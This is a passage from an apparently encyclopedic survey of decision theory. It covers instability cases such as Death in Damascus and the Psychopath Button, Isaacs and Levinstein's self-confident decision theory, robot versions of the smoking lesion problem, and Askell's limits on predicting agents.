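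People may also judge that Johnny shouldn't press because they dislike risk. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* combines deliberation in steps with Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which lets an agent give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. For example, if Johnny weights the good outcome by the square of its probability, his equilibrium credence that he will press falls from about 0.10 to about 0.05, but he still ends with a tie between pressing and not pressing.

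Bales (2020) argues in *Intentions and instability* that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions rather than outward acts like pressing a button. But Schwarz argues in *Objects of Choice* that options can't be intentions.

*The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, a paper accepted by the *Philosophical Quarterly*, argues that, given minimal assumptions, a principle that is hard to deny leads to instability. Suppose an agent can't affect whether it rains, and two acts are equally good if it stays dry. According to the principle, she should then rank the acts as she would on the supposition that it rains. Standard CDT obeys this principle. If the paper is right, a theory that tells Johnny not to press and is never unstable has to reject the principle.

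### Whether EDT escapes

EDT seems to avoid these problems. Under EDT, the man should stay in Damascus and Johnny should not press the button, since pressing has a value of −89 by its formula. Arntzenius has two reasons for not adopting EDT.

In one example, a bettor who follows EDT loses money. She thinks the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of a long series of games. For every game she must bet either on the Yankees, winning $1 or losing $2, or on the Red Sox, winning $2 or losing $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. EDT favors the Red Sox whichever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and if they win a tenth of the games, she loses an average of 70 cents a game. According to Arntzenius, a bettor who follows CDT keeps his 0.9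 credence that the Yankees will win, always bets on them, and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that the man who follows CDT has no credences about which bet he will make. Suppose instead that he has these option-credences, as Arntzenius's own theory requires, and hears that he will lose. If he expects to bet on the Yankees, he must expect them to lose, so betting on the Red Sox looks better. Once he expects to bet on the Red Sox, the same reasoning makes betting on the Yankees look better. He is then in the same position as the man in Damascus, and it is no longer clear that he will win money.

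The other reason is that EDT may also be unstable. Its advice stays the same only if the agent's conditional credences, such as Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath if he presses, stay the same while he deliberates. Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that they can change. If a lesion or gene makes people act in a certain way by giving them certain desires, an agent who already feels those desires (the "tickle") learns nothing more from her act about whether she has the lesion or gene. The act is then no longer a bad sign, so EDT and CDT agree. Simon Huttegger has since developed a theory of deliberation in which EDT and CDT come to agree in Newcomb's problem, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends his framework to Death in Damascus. If deliberation makes EDT agree with CDT in this way, EDT may also share CDT's instability, since Arntzenius points out that an evidential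 decision theorist whose conditional credences can change may be bound to regret whatever she decides.

### Breaking the tie

Joyce and Armendt both say that once the man in Damascus reaches equilibrium, he should pick a city as a shopper picks one of several identical tins. Armendt also offers "just pick" as a rule of thumb for people who recognize that they face this kind of problem, because the exact equilibrium can be very hard to find in less tidy cases. Both philosophers accept that the agent will have grounds for regret whichever option he picks.

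But how often he picks each option has to match his credences. Suppose Johnny knows that he settles ties by pressing half the time, and that these presses are as good a sign of psychopathy as any others. His credence that he will press should then be 0.5. At that credence, pressing is worth 10 − 49.5 = −39.5, so the options are not tied. The equilibrium holds only if he thinks he would press about one time in ten. Schwarz notes in his blog post *Dicing with death* that if deliberation can end in indecision, something other than deliberation has to break the tie. Nothing in CDT's formula ensures that this tie-breaker will pick each option with the right frequency.

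Schwarz's post is about a case that Arif Ahmed published in 2014. A merchant in Damascus offers to toss a coin, for a small fee, to decide which of two cities a man will go to. Death can foresee whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land. The man has a 10% chance of surviving if he chooses a city himself and a 50% chance if he uses the coin, so paying for the toss seems an obviously good idea.

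CDT never recommends the coin. With the figures above, the coin gives him half a chance of surviving and half a chance of paying for the trip, so it is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, minus the fee. U(Aleppo) and U(Damascus) always add up to 0.9, so whatever his credences, at least one city is worth 0.45 or more, and so more than the coin. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu replies that we need to know how Death makes his predictions before we trust our intuition about the coin, and that a causal decision theorist may simply accept the advice not to buy it. Death's methods do matter. If Death can't foresee how the man breaks ties, then a man at equilibrium has about a 50% chance of surviving without the coin, and the fee is wasted. But then the book is not 90% reliable about people like him, which contradicts the story. If Death can foresee how he breaks ties, the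 coin is well worth the fee, but CDT still implies that he shouldn't buy it.

The LessWrong page *Death in Damascus* records a related objection that Yudkowsky put to Joyce. Suppose Death is never wrong, the trip is free, and when the man chooses a city he can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. At equilibrium he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. CDT's formula then gives the ticket an expected payout of $5.50 whichever city he chooses, so he buys it. But he knows that Death will be wherever he is, so the ticket can't pay.

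A defender can say that the man's mistake was his choice of city and not the ticket, which would have paid if he had gone to the other city. However, he knew before he bought it that he would choose the wrong city. The same mismatch exists in the version with a 90% reliable book. At equilibrium the man thinks he has a 10% chance of surviving, yet CDT evaluates going using a 55% chance of survival and staying using a 45% chance. Causal decision theorists think this is correct, because his choice does not affect where Death is. Critics object that CDT lets him use a forecast of his choice to estimate where Death is, but then makes him ignore the evidence the choice itself would give him.

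Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, raises a different problem for Arntzenius. He argues that in many of these cases the mixed decision at the end of deliberation seems right only because expected utility is calculated incorrectly. He tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

### Where deliberation starts and when it stops

The man in Damascus ends up at 0.4375 wherever he begins, but where other agents end up can depend on where they begin. Schwarz describes two opaque boxes, one black and one white, and a psychologist who has put $10 in the box she thinks the agent would take and nothing in the other. Suppose instead that the psychologist puts $10 in the black box if she predicts black but only $6 in the white box if she predicts white, and that she is always right. If q is the agent's credence in taking the black box, then black is worth 10q to the agent and white is worth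 6 × (1 − q). The two are equal at q = 0.375.

This is an equilibrium, but any small deviation from it grows. If she starts at 0.5, she moves towards certainty that she will take the black box, and gets $10. If she starts at 0.3, perhaps because she usually prefers white things, she moves towards the white box and gets $6. Both acts are ratifiable and she follows the rule at each step, but she can still end up with $4 less because of a habit that has nothing to do with money.

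Arntzenius responds by adding that an ideally rational person is always in an equilibrium with the highest utility available. He treats the step-by-step process only as a way of showing that equilibria exist, because an ideal agent would never have had the wrong credences to begin with. This gives the right answer about the boxes, but it is little help to someone whose credence that she will take the black box is 0.3. By her own estimate the white box is worth $4.20 and the black one $3, so she would have to become confident that she will take the black box while it looks worse to her.

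In games, starting credences can help players coordinate. Suppose two friends have lost each other in a town. Each can go to the station or the market, and both places are equally good for meeting. If they start with the same credences, and think each of them is slightly more likely to go to the station, each has a reason to lean towards the station and to expect the other to do the same. Skyrms proved a general result about games in which all the players start with the same credences about everyone's choices, treat those choices as independent, and know one another's rules for revising their credences. In these games, the equilibria of deliberation are exactly the Nash equilibria, in which no player would gain by changing only her own choice. Arntzenius admits that these assumptions are strong.

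An agent may also run out of time. Suppose the man in Damascus has to leave after one step. If he started at 0.2, he is now at 0.387, where Aleppo is worth 0.49 and Damascus 0.41, so he should go. If he started at 0.9, he is at 0.540 and should stay. Armendt accepts both results. He thinks CDT applies at every moment of deliberation, to whatever the agent then believes, and doesn't require him to reach equilibrium. Further thought takes time and effort, and is worthwhile only when its expected benefit is at least as great as that of acting now. Joyce's requirement applies only to free information, so he would agree that an agent may stop early when thinking takes too much of either. Armendt denies that there is one right act for everybody who faces the problem, which will dissatisfy anyone who wants decision theory to identify one.

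In another case, reaching equilibrium is the worst thing the man could do. Schwarz imagines that Death is right only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister is watching and will kill the man if he ends up unsure what he will do. He has a 40% chance of surviving if he picks either city straight away, and no chance if he deliberates until he is undecided. The case doesn't depend on the sister responding abruptly to his credences, which Arntzenius would exclude on the ground that physical processes are continuous. Suppose the chance that she kills him rises smoothly as he becomes less sure. This reduces his chance of surviving by the same proportion in both cities, so it gives him no reason to favor either one. If the trip is free, deliberation still leads him to a credence of one half in each, where the danger from her is greatest.

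### Choosing or forecasting

When the man's credence that he will go rises from 0.2 to 0.387, he may be forecasting his choice or starting to make it.

If he is forecasting, his evidence is that he has just noticed Aleppo looks better to him. How much this should raise his probability of going depends on how reliably he does what currently looks best, so he can't set the index of caution wherever he likes. A man who always acts on his latest thought should become almost certain that he will go, and after the next thought almost certain that he will stay. Small steps make sense only for a man who expects to think again before he acts. But if he understands the whole process, he can foresee where it will end and should set his probability to 0.4375 immediately. Arntzenius's ideal agent doesn't need to deliberate further because he is like this.

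If the man is choosing, the number measures how far he has made up his mind. Levi could accept that, since he objects only to calling such a number a credence. But the man also uses the number to estimate where Death will be, so it needs to be an accurate forecast. A half-formed intention to go to Aleppo is useful evidence about Death's appointment book only if men with that intention go to Aleppo more often than others do.

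Joyce can combine the two views because he thinks an agent's belief about her own decision helps to make itself true. This works best when deliberation ends in certainty, as it does for someone who decides to take both of Newcomb's boxes. The man in Damascus ends with a credence of 0.4375 that he will go to Aleppo, which doesn't cause him either to go or to stay. That credence would be accurate if men in his state of mind went to Aleppo about 44% of the time. He can't make this true by believing it, and if he has never faced such a choice before, he has little evidence about it.

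## Agents that do not know their own beliefs and desires

The man in Damascus knew exactly what he believed and wanted, and could calculate the value of each city from that. Ordinary people seldom know themselves this well. Someone may think she wants to lose weight more than she wants a snack, and then be surprised to find herself eating another cookie. The formulas still rank her options, because they use her actual credences and utilities. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* (*Mind*), Isaacs and Levinstein argue that this ranking is sometimes wrong and that a small change to the formulas would correct it.

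### Why self-knowledge runs out

A condition is luminous if, whenever it holds, an agent can know that it holds. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that only trivial conditions are luminous. His best-known example is feeling cold. Suppose a woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she pays attention to how she feels.

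1. Take any moment at which she knows that she feels cold. A thousandth of a second later, her feeling and her confidence have hardly changed.
2. If she no longer felt cold at the later moment, her belief then would be false, though she would hold it almost as confidently. Her earlier belief would have been true only by luck, and so would not have been knowledge. So if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next.
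3. Now suppose that feeling cold is luminous. At dawn she feels cold, so she knows it, so she feels cold a moment later, so she knows it then, and so on until noon.

But she feels hot at noon, so feeling cold can't be luminous. The same argument works for having a credence of at least 0.5 in rain, if that credence falls slowly over a morning.

Selim Berker replied in 2008 that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may be too closely connected for a person to have one without the other in this way. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that Berker's principle covers only people who have done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold. It doesn't cover snap judgements, and people make many choices quickly. The problem for decision theory would disappear only if people were always certain of all their credences, which is hard to believe.

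### Acts the agent may be unable to perform

An agent can also be wrong about her options. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine John, who sees $100 on the sidewalk and bends down to pick it up. His back gives out, he doesn't get the money, and he spends three days in the hospital. He thought picking up the money was one of his options, but it wasn't. He couldn't hedge against this either. Someone who is unsure about the weather can make a smaller bet on it, but John can't get part of the money by reaching part of the way to the ground.

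If John's option is "pick up the $100", his calculation leaves out the risk to his back, just as "eat a blueberry" left out the risk of poison. Schwarz gives a more extreme example, in which he is nearly certain that he can raise his arms but gives a little credence to being a brain in a vat with no arms. If "raise my arms" were one of his options, it would look attractive just because someone who raises his arms isn't a brain in a vat, which is no reason to raise them.

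We might therefore allow only options that the agent is certain she can carry out. Schwarz objects with Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman controls his posture so finely that he is in effect choosing between thousands of slightly different joint positions. He can't describe these positions, let alone be certain that he can produce each one. Treating his options as decisions or attempts doesn't help much, because "I decide to shoot at the target" fits thousands of them equally well. He might also be unsure what he has decided, or whether he has the willpower to decide it.

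Schwarz's own solution comes from robotics. A robot's control program chooses between motor commands, and each command can have a label in the robot's probability model that doesn't describe any movement. The robot learns from experience that it moves left 90% of the time after choosing label X, and less often on a slippery floor. Schwarz suggests modelling all decisions in this way, with labels for the internal states that control behavior. John then has a label after which he expects to pick up the money, and he can take into account what he knows about his back. If he is wrong about what will follow, he has made an ordinary mistake about the world, and he may still have chosen rationally.

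This leaves one kind of case unsolved. Suppose a demon will strike an agent down as soon as it detects that she is about to decide to turn left, so she can't make that decision. Schwarz excludes such cases by restricting decision theory to agents who fully control their decisions. He is more worried about an agent who merely suspects that there is a demon. Her suspicion is a reason not to decide to turn left, but the formulas don't reflect it, because if she succeeds in making that decision, there is no demon.

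### A bet that cannot be won

Isaacs and Levinstein begin their case against the standard formulas with two bets. In the first, Jane has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain, and she takes a bet that wins her $2 if it stays dry and costs her $1 if it rains. It rains, and she loses. This was bad luck, since someone with exactly her credences, utilities and options could have won.

In the second case, Jane's credence in rain is again 0.5, but she is only 50% sure that her credence is 0.5. The new bet wins $2 if her credence in rain is anything other than 0.5 and loses $1 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so by the standard formulas she should take it. But her credence is 0.5, so she will lose. Anyone else in her decision situation (the combination of her actual credences, utilities and available acts) would also lose.

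Isaacs and Levinstein propose a principle, Anti-Futility, to rule out such choices. In a choice between A and B, a rational agent won't choose A if the facts of her decision situation guarantee that A will turn out worse than B. This is stronger than the familiar rule against choosing an act that is worse than another in every possible state. The familiar rule doesn't exclude Jane's bet, because she thinks it quite possible that her credence isn't 0.5, in which case the bet would win.

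Isaacs and Levinstein compare Jane's uncertainty about her own credence to uncertainty about a logical truth, since neither the credence nor the truth could be different while her situation stays the same. A critic can use the same comparison to defend Jane. Someone who hasn't worked out 4,871 × 3,996 may lose a bet on the answer that she could never have won, and we would more readily call her ignorant than irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein can reply that a decision theory can't easily supply the answer to every arithmetic problem, but it already uses Jane's credences to make its recommendation. If her credence in rain is one of the theory's inputs, the theory needn't treat it as unknown.

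### Self-confident decision theory

They call a decision theory self-confident if it ignores every possibility in which the agent's decision situation differs from what it actually is. Let D be the statement that her credences, utilities and available acts are the ones she in fact has. EDT's formula becomes

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A and D) × U(O),

and in Lewis's version of CDT the credence P(K) becomes P(K | D). The agent doesn't need to know that D is true, or even be able to say what D is. Her actual credences, utilities and options determine all the numbers in the formula.

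The change makes no difference for anything unrelated to her decision situation. For example, she will pay the same as before for a bet on a horse race. But she should pay anything up to $1 for a bet that pays $1 if her credences are what they in fact are, no matter how unsure of them she is.

The change also applies to mistakes about options. Suppose a diner, similar to one made famous by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, believes that an unfamiliar restaurant serves only salmon and steak. She would order the salmon in an ordinary restaurant and the steak in a good one, and she thinks that only good restaurants offer frogs' legs. She can in fact order frogs' legs here, but she doesn't know it. According to self-confident decision theory, she should order the steak, because steak is the better choice given what she can actually order.

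In a longer example, Isaacs and Levinstein show how an agent who follows the standard formulas can lose money whatever happens. Jane's credence in rain is now either 0.6 ("high") or 0.4 ("low"), and she is 50% sure of each. There are four possibilities, depending on whether it rains and whether her credence is high. Her credences in them depend on which credence in rain she has:

| | Rain, high | Rain, low | Dry, high | Dry, low |
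|---|---|---|---|---|
| If her credence is high | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| If her credence is low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Someone offers her two bets at 25 cents each. The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low, and the second pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high.

If her credence is high, she thinks the first bet has a 0.3 chance of winning, so it is worth 30 cents to her and she buys it. The second is worth only 20 cents, so she declines it. But the first bet pays only if her credence is low, so she loses her 25 cents. If her credence is low, the values are reversed. She buys the second bet, which pays only if her credence is high, so she loses in this case too.

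| | Rain, high | Rain, low | Dry, high | Dry, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ |
| Self-confident formula | −25¢ | +75¢ | +75¢ | −25¢ |

The second row follows from the same credences. If Jane's credence is high and she conditions on that fact, the first bet has no chance of winning, so she declines it. The second bet has a 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 chance of winning, so it is worth 40 cents and she buys it. If her credence is low, she buys the first bet for the same reason. In either case, she loses only if she is wrong about the weather.

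A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Jane's credences obey the laws of probability, so she is safe from the usual kind, in which the agent buys the same bets in every possible world. She still loses because she buys different bets in different worlds, though the offers and prices are the same in all of them. Isaacs and Levinstein call this a fixed-option Dutch book.

They also say that an agent who follows the standard formula is vulnerable to the sure loss if she could think, for some quantity and some number x, "Supposing that I expect this quantity to be at least x, I still expect it to be less than x." When Jane's credence in rain is low, she thinks that even if her credence were high, the probability of rain would be only 0.4. This distrust of her own opinion may be reasonable if her opinions are as hidden from her as a stranger's, and it seems harsh that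 she should lose money for it. Self-confident Jane can distrust herself and still avoid the sure loss.

### What Good's theorem shows

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent can't expect to do worse by acting on free information. In symbols,

Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max EU(A),

where the sum runs over a set of possibilities E, exactly one of which is true, and "max" picks out the best act. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that nobody has to learn anything for this to hold. The theorem compares choosing with one's present credences to choosing with those credences conditional on whichever E is true. If the possibilities are the decision situations that the agent might be in, she should expect to do better by conditioning on her actual one.

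Jane's bets illustrate this. Suppose her credence is high. By her own estimate, following the standard formula and buying the first bet is worth 30 − 25 = 5 cents. She can also estimate what conditioning on her true situation would bring:

- If her credence is high, she would buy the second bet, with a 0.4 chance of winning, and gain 15 cents on average.
- If her credence is low, she would buy the first bet. She thinks rain would then have a probability of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so she would expect to gain 35 cents.

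She thinks these cases equally likely, so the average is 25 cents, which is five times better.

Isaacs and Levinstein mention in a footnote that the theorem compares Jane's present credences with conditional versions of those credences, and does not cover the credences she would have if her situation were different. A third bet shows why this limit matters. It costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the weather stays dry and her credence is low. She always declines it under the standard formula, because she never gives it more than a 0.3 chance of winning. She buys it under the self-confident formula if her credence is low, because she then uses a probability of 0.6 for dry weather.

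But suppose her credence is high and she is judging the two formulas as general rules for herself. She thinks the probability of dry weather would be only 0.4 even if her credence were low. She therefore expects the self-confident rule to lose 10 cents in that case, or 5 cents on average, so she prefers the standard rule for this bet.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent's acts are independent of the states of the world, and it can fail when they aren't. An agent who follows EDT might face a version of Newcomb's problem in which she can look inside the opaque box before choosing. She knows that she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. Looking is therefore worth $11,000 to her and not looking $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid free information. Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and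 Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it.

In the paper on luminosity, Isaacs and Levinstein respond that if EDT or CDT ever favors the unconditional credences, this shows only that the theory is mistaken. On any standard measure of accuracy, an agent must expect her credences to be at least as accurate after conditioning on a truth. Isaacs and Levinstein think more accurate credences can't be worse for making decisions. A one-boxer need not accept this, because people who look in the box have more accurate credences and usually leave with much less money. The theorem therefore supports self-confidence better for ordinary bets like Jane's first two than for the problems on which EDT and CDT disagree.

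### Can an agent follow a theory she cannot apply?

Self-confident agents may do things that make no sense to them. To gain a nickel, such an agent would bet her life that her decision situation is the one she is actually in. She would win, but she might well expect to die, and she would have no idea why she had taken the bet. Frank Jackson argued in 1991 that a guide to action must be "a story from the inside of an agent", and self-confident decision theory seems to fail this requirement.

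Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the standard formulas can't always guide an agent's choice either. Consider someone who has a high credence in rain but is very uncertain what her credence is. By the standard formula, she should accept an even bet on rain because her credence is high. But she doesn't know that it is high, so she can't use this fact to guide her choice. They describe any agent who doesn't fully know her decision situation as something of a sleepwalker, and ask why such an agent shouldn't take winning bets.

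The reply shows that no theory can guarantee guidance, but it leaves out a difference between the two agents. The person who accepts the even bet needs only to be confident that it will rain, since her confidence can move her to bet without her putting a number on it. The person who bets her life for a nickel acts against what she believes, so she needs some mechanism that consults her credences and overrides what she thinks about them.

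An engineer could build such a mechanism. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a robot servant, Hal, whose builder can't make him certain of his own credences and utilities but can give him any rule for turning them into acts. If she wants Hal to choose well, she should give him a self-confident rule. They conclude that such a rule would be good for people too. The example works better as a guide for builders than as grounds for criticizing Jane, who can't reprogram herself.

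If a theory can tell people to act as though they were sure of their actual credences and utilities, it could just as well tell them to act as though they were sure of their actual height, and they would then win all their bets about it. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that decision theory already takes an agent's credences, utilities and options as inputs, whereas her height would be an extra one. They do not object to building a robot whose choices depend on its height.

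Some philosophers would deny that a self-confident agent could be unsure of herself. On their view, a credence is just whatever best explains an agent's choices, so someone who would bet at any odds that her credence is 0.6 is certain that it is. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that inferring credences from bets in this way assumes the standard formula, on which agents maximize ordinary expected utility. They also prove that an agent with suitable patterns of preference and confidence can be represented as following self-confident EDT. The proof takes judgements of the form "this is likelier than that" as basic, alongside preferences, so it won't satisfy someone who takes only choices as basic.

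### The smoking lesion and the tickle defense

Ignorance of one's desires also matters in the dispute between EDT and CDT. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes cancer and also causes people to smoke by giving them an urge to smoke. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. Suppose half of all people have the urge, and 80% of those with the urge smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. The probability of cancer is 0.8 for people with the urge and 0.1 for people without it, whether or not they smoke. An agent values smoking at 10 and getting cancer at −100.

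If she smokes, there is an 80% chance that she has the urge, so her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. If she doesn't, it is 0.24. By EDT's formula, smoking is worth 10 − 66 = −56 and abstaining is worth −24, so EDT recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking adds 10 and has no effect on her chance of cancer.

Many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem think that CDT is right here. One comment in the online discussion of *The Smoking Lesion* suggests a reason. Newcomb's predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it detects a disposition to take both boxes, so the disposition itself costs the agent money. A disposition to smoke does no harm and only shares a cause with cancer.

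Philosophers call Eells's argument the tickle defense of EDT. An agent who feels the urge to smoke (the "tickle") puts her probability of cancer at 0.8 whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining is worth −80. EDT then recommends smoking, as CDT does.

The defense needs two assumptions. The lesion must affect her choice only through beliefs and desires that she can take into account, and she must know what these are. If she can't tell whether she feels the urge, lighting a cigarette is still evidence that she has the lesion. Eells's original version also assumed that once we fix whether someone has the common cause, its effects are independent of one another. Eells and Sober later defended EDT without that assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*. Huttegger's theory of deliberation instead relaxes the assumption that the agent knows her beliefs and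 desires. She need not know them completely at the start and can approach complete knowledge by deliberating.

### Robots that cannot see what they want

Abram Demski, later a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, objects that the problem is badly posed. It says that people with the lesion smoke more, but if the agents follow EDT and EDT tells them to abstain, then they don't smoke more. His blog post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) describes a stronger version of the problem. (A "steelman" is the best version of an argument that one can construct for somebody else.)

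Demski imagines robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs about the world but has no access to its desires. The other stores the utilities and combines them with those beliefs to choose an act. Because the first part can't observe how the second works, the robot has no tickle to notice and can learn about its desires only from what it does.

Half of the robots love smoking and half don't. A hunter has a list of the serial numbers of all the smoke-lovers. He destroys every robot on the list, whether or not it smokes, and leaves the others alone. The robots know this, but they have never seen the list.

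| | If destroyed | If not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| A smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| A smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Another robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Another robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Smoking always adds 10 for a smoke-lover, so one that follows CDT smokes. Demski also supposes that each robot occasionally smokes at random, as learning programs often try actions out. If smoke-lovers following EDT smoked freely, a robot that smoked would almost certainly be on the list, and they would stop. But if they smoked no more often than the other robots, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list, and they would start.

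A reader of the post worked out the final outcome. When half of the robots are smoke-lovers, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others, though still almost never. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover. To a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50, the same as abstaining. The hunter still destroys the smoke-lovers, even though they give up nearly all their smoking. Choosing a policy in advance wouldn't help, because the robots know no more about their desires at the start.

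Demski admits that this is a bad way to design a robot, but he thinks it is a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems and a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

In a comment on the post, Johannes Treutlein changed the payoffs so that CDT does worse. Smoking is now worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that will survive, because it makes a survivor terribly sick. Smoking is worth −100 to any other robot, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot. A smoke-lover following CDT thinks it has a 50% chance of being on the list, so smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and it abstains. A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers would smoke, so if it smokes it must be on the list, and it therefore smokes and gets 10.

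The self-confident formulas give the better result in both versions. Once a smoke-lover conditions on its actual utilities, it is certain that it is on the list, so it values smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100 in Demski's version, and at 10 and 0 in Treutlein's. The other robots abstain in both versions.

| What a smoke-lover does | Demski's version | Treutlein's version |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Almost never smokes | Smokes |
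| CDT | Smokes | Abstains |
| Self-confident EDT or CDT | Smokes | Smokes |

Treutlein thinks the trouble arises because the smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't one, but evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. He suggests evaluating each possible type with that type's own utilities. But then every robot does the same calculation and makes the same choice. In Demski's version, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining is worth −50, so all the robots smoke, including those that would rather not. The self-confident formulas remove the mismatch between type and utilities by using the robot's actual utilities throughout.

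Another reader defended CDT's answer to Treutlein with the example of a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. A good person who can't tell whether she is good seems right to leave the sword alone. Self-confident decision theory tells her to pick it up, and every good person who does so benefits. The reader objects, as Jackson did, that she can't know she would benefit.

Demski later suggested another remedy, which resembles Jeffrey's test of ratifiability but judges acts by their effects, as CDT does. In Demski's original version of the problem, this remedy leads smoke-lovers to smoke. In Treutlein's version, it permits either choice. A smoke-lover that expects to smoke concludes that it is on the list and is happy to smoke, while one that expects to abstain remains unsure whether it is on the list and finds smoking too dangerous.

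The self-confident formulas avoid this second outcome because they take the utilities directly from the part of the robot that has them, before any act reveals them. They also yield Eells's conclusion about the lesion without requiring the agent to notice her urge, but they depend on his other assumption, that the lesion affects smoking only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the lesion instead made people smoke by reflex, smoking would still be bad news after conditioning on her decision situation, and self-confident EDT would still recommend abstaining.

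### Reasoning by cases

Isaacs and Levinstein give two examples in which self-confident theories are easier to follow than standard ones. Self-confident theories depend on facts that the agent may not know, but in these examples the agent can see that the answer is the same whatever those facts are.

Susan would rather smoke any cigarette than none, but she doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She believes that people who prefer one of these brands are especially likely to have a condition that causes both that preference and cancer, though she isn't sure which brand she believes this about. Someone offers her a Camel. She in fact prefers Camels and believes that Camel-lovers are the ones at risk, so standard EDT requires her to refuse. She can't work this out because she doesn't know that she has this preference and this belief. But she can see that, given either preference,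 accepting the Camel can't be evidence about which one she has, so she can tell that self-confident EDT permits her to smoke.

The other example is a version of the Psychopath Button. Suppose Paul's payoffs for pressing are the same as Johnny's, 10 or −100. Paul would prefer a world without psychopaths, but his credence that he has this preference is 0.4. If he has it, he thinks there is a 0.2 chance that he is a psychopath, and if he doesn't, there is no chance. His credence that he is a psychopath is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so he is fairly confident that he isn't one.

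By CDT's formula, pressing is worth 0.08 × (−100) + 0.92 × 10 = 1.2, so he should press, although he can't tell this because he doesn't know his utilities. Self-confident CDT uses the credence of 0.2, and pressing is then worth −20 + 8 = −12. Paul can work out that he shouldn't press by considering two cases:

1. If he prefers a world without psychopaths, he is too likely to be one himself for pressing to be worth the risk.
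2. If he prefers to let psychopaths live, he has no reason to press.

This gives the verdict that Egan wanted. Joyce and Arntzenius did not reach it, since their deliberators ended with a tie between pressing and not pressing. Isaacs and Levinstein think the verdict counts against CDT, which they say always prescribes pressing. Joyce would deny that CDT always prescribes this, because he thinks Paul must first take account of the evidence his own inclination to press provides.

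The solution also depends on how they fill in the story, and they acknowledge that the Psychopath Button case has many versions. Psychopathy has to affect what Paul wants. If it showed only in a willingness to act on impulse, conditioning on his utilities wouldn't raise his credence that he is a psychopath. Paul also has to be unsure of his desires. If he already knew he preferred a world without psychopaths, conditioning on that preference would change nothing. If he still thought that pressing would be a sign of psychopathy, he would be in the same position as Johnny, whose reasons to press weaken as he becomes more confident that he will.

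## When a formal agent can reason about its own action

Jane lost money because she didn't know her own credences. A computer program can have the opposite problem. If it has its own source code in memory, it may work out what it is about to do before it has compared its options, and this conclusion can affect which option it takes.

### A forecast that makes itself false

Even a machine with complete information can't always predict what an agent will do. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts people's next acts with 99% accuracy. One test subject, Bob, is a rebel who does an act if the forecast he sees gives it a probability below 50%, and otherwise doesn't. The researchers ask the machine what Bob will do once he has seen its answer. If it displays 70%, he won't do the act, and if it displays 20%, he will, so any figure it shows him will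 be badly wrong.

Askell points out that three assumptions can't all be true: that some process accurately predicts every process, that some process responds to any forecast of its behavior by doing something else, and that the two can run together. Rejecting the third would mean supposing that the machine would break down whenever the researchers tried the experiment, which there is no reason to expect. Askell suggests accepting instead that nobody can always predict agents who are free to choose as Bob does, even with full information about them and even if they never choose at random. This claim is weaker than the ban on option-credences because it allows that agents can often predict themselves, but it also covers other people's predictions.

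The halting problem in computer science has the same structure. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program, whether it would stop running. A programmer could then write a program that runs H on its own code, stops if H outputs "it runs forever", and runs forever if H outputs "it stops". H would be wrong about this program, so no such H can exist.

The limit on predicting Bob applies only to forecasts he sees. A second machine whose screen is hidden from him could easily predict that he will refuse after seeing 70%. The limit also depends on Bob's response being abrupt. If he did the act with probability 1 − p whenever he saw a forecast of p, a forecast of 0.5 would be exactly right, just as the man in Damascus has an equilibrium when his credences change smoothly.

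Askell also considers a version in which Bob is his own prediction machine. He might be unable to avoid accurately forecasting his act between deciding and acting, in which case he could never rebel against the forecast. A program that tried to forecast its act by running a complete copy of itself would never finish, because the copy would have to run its own copy, and so on. But a program can sometimes prove what it will do without running itself.

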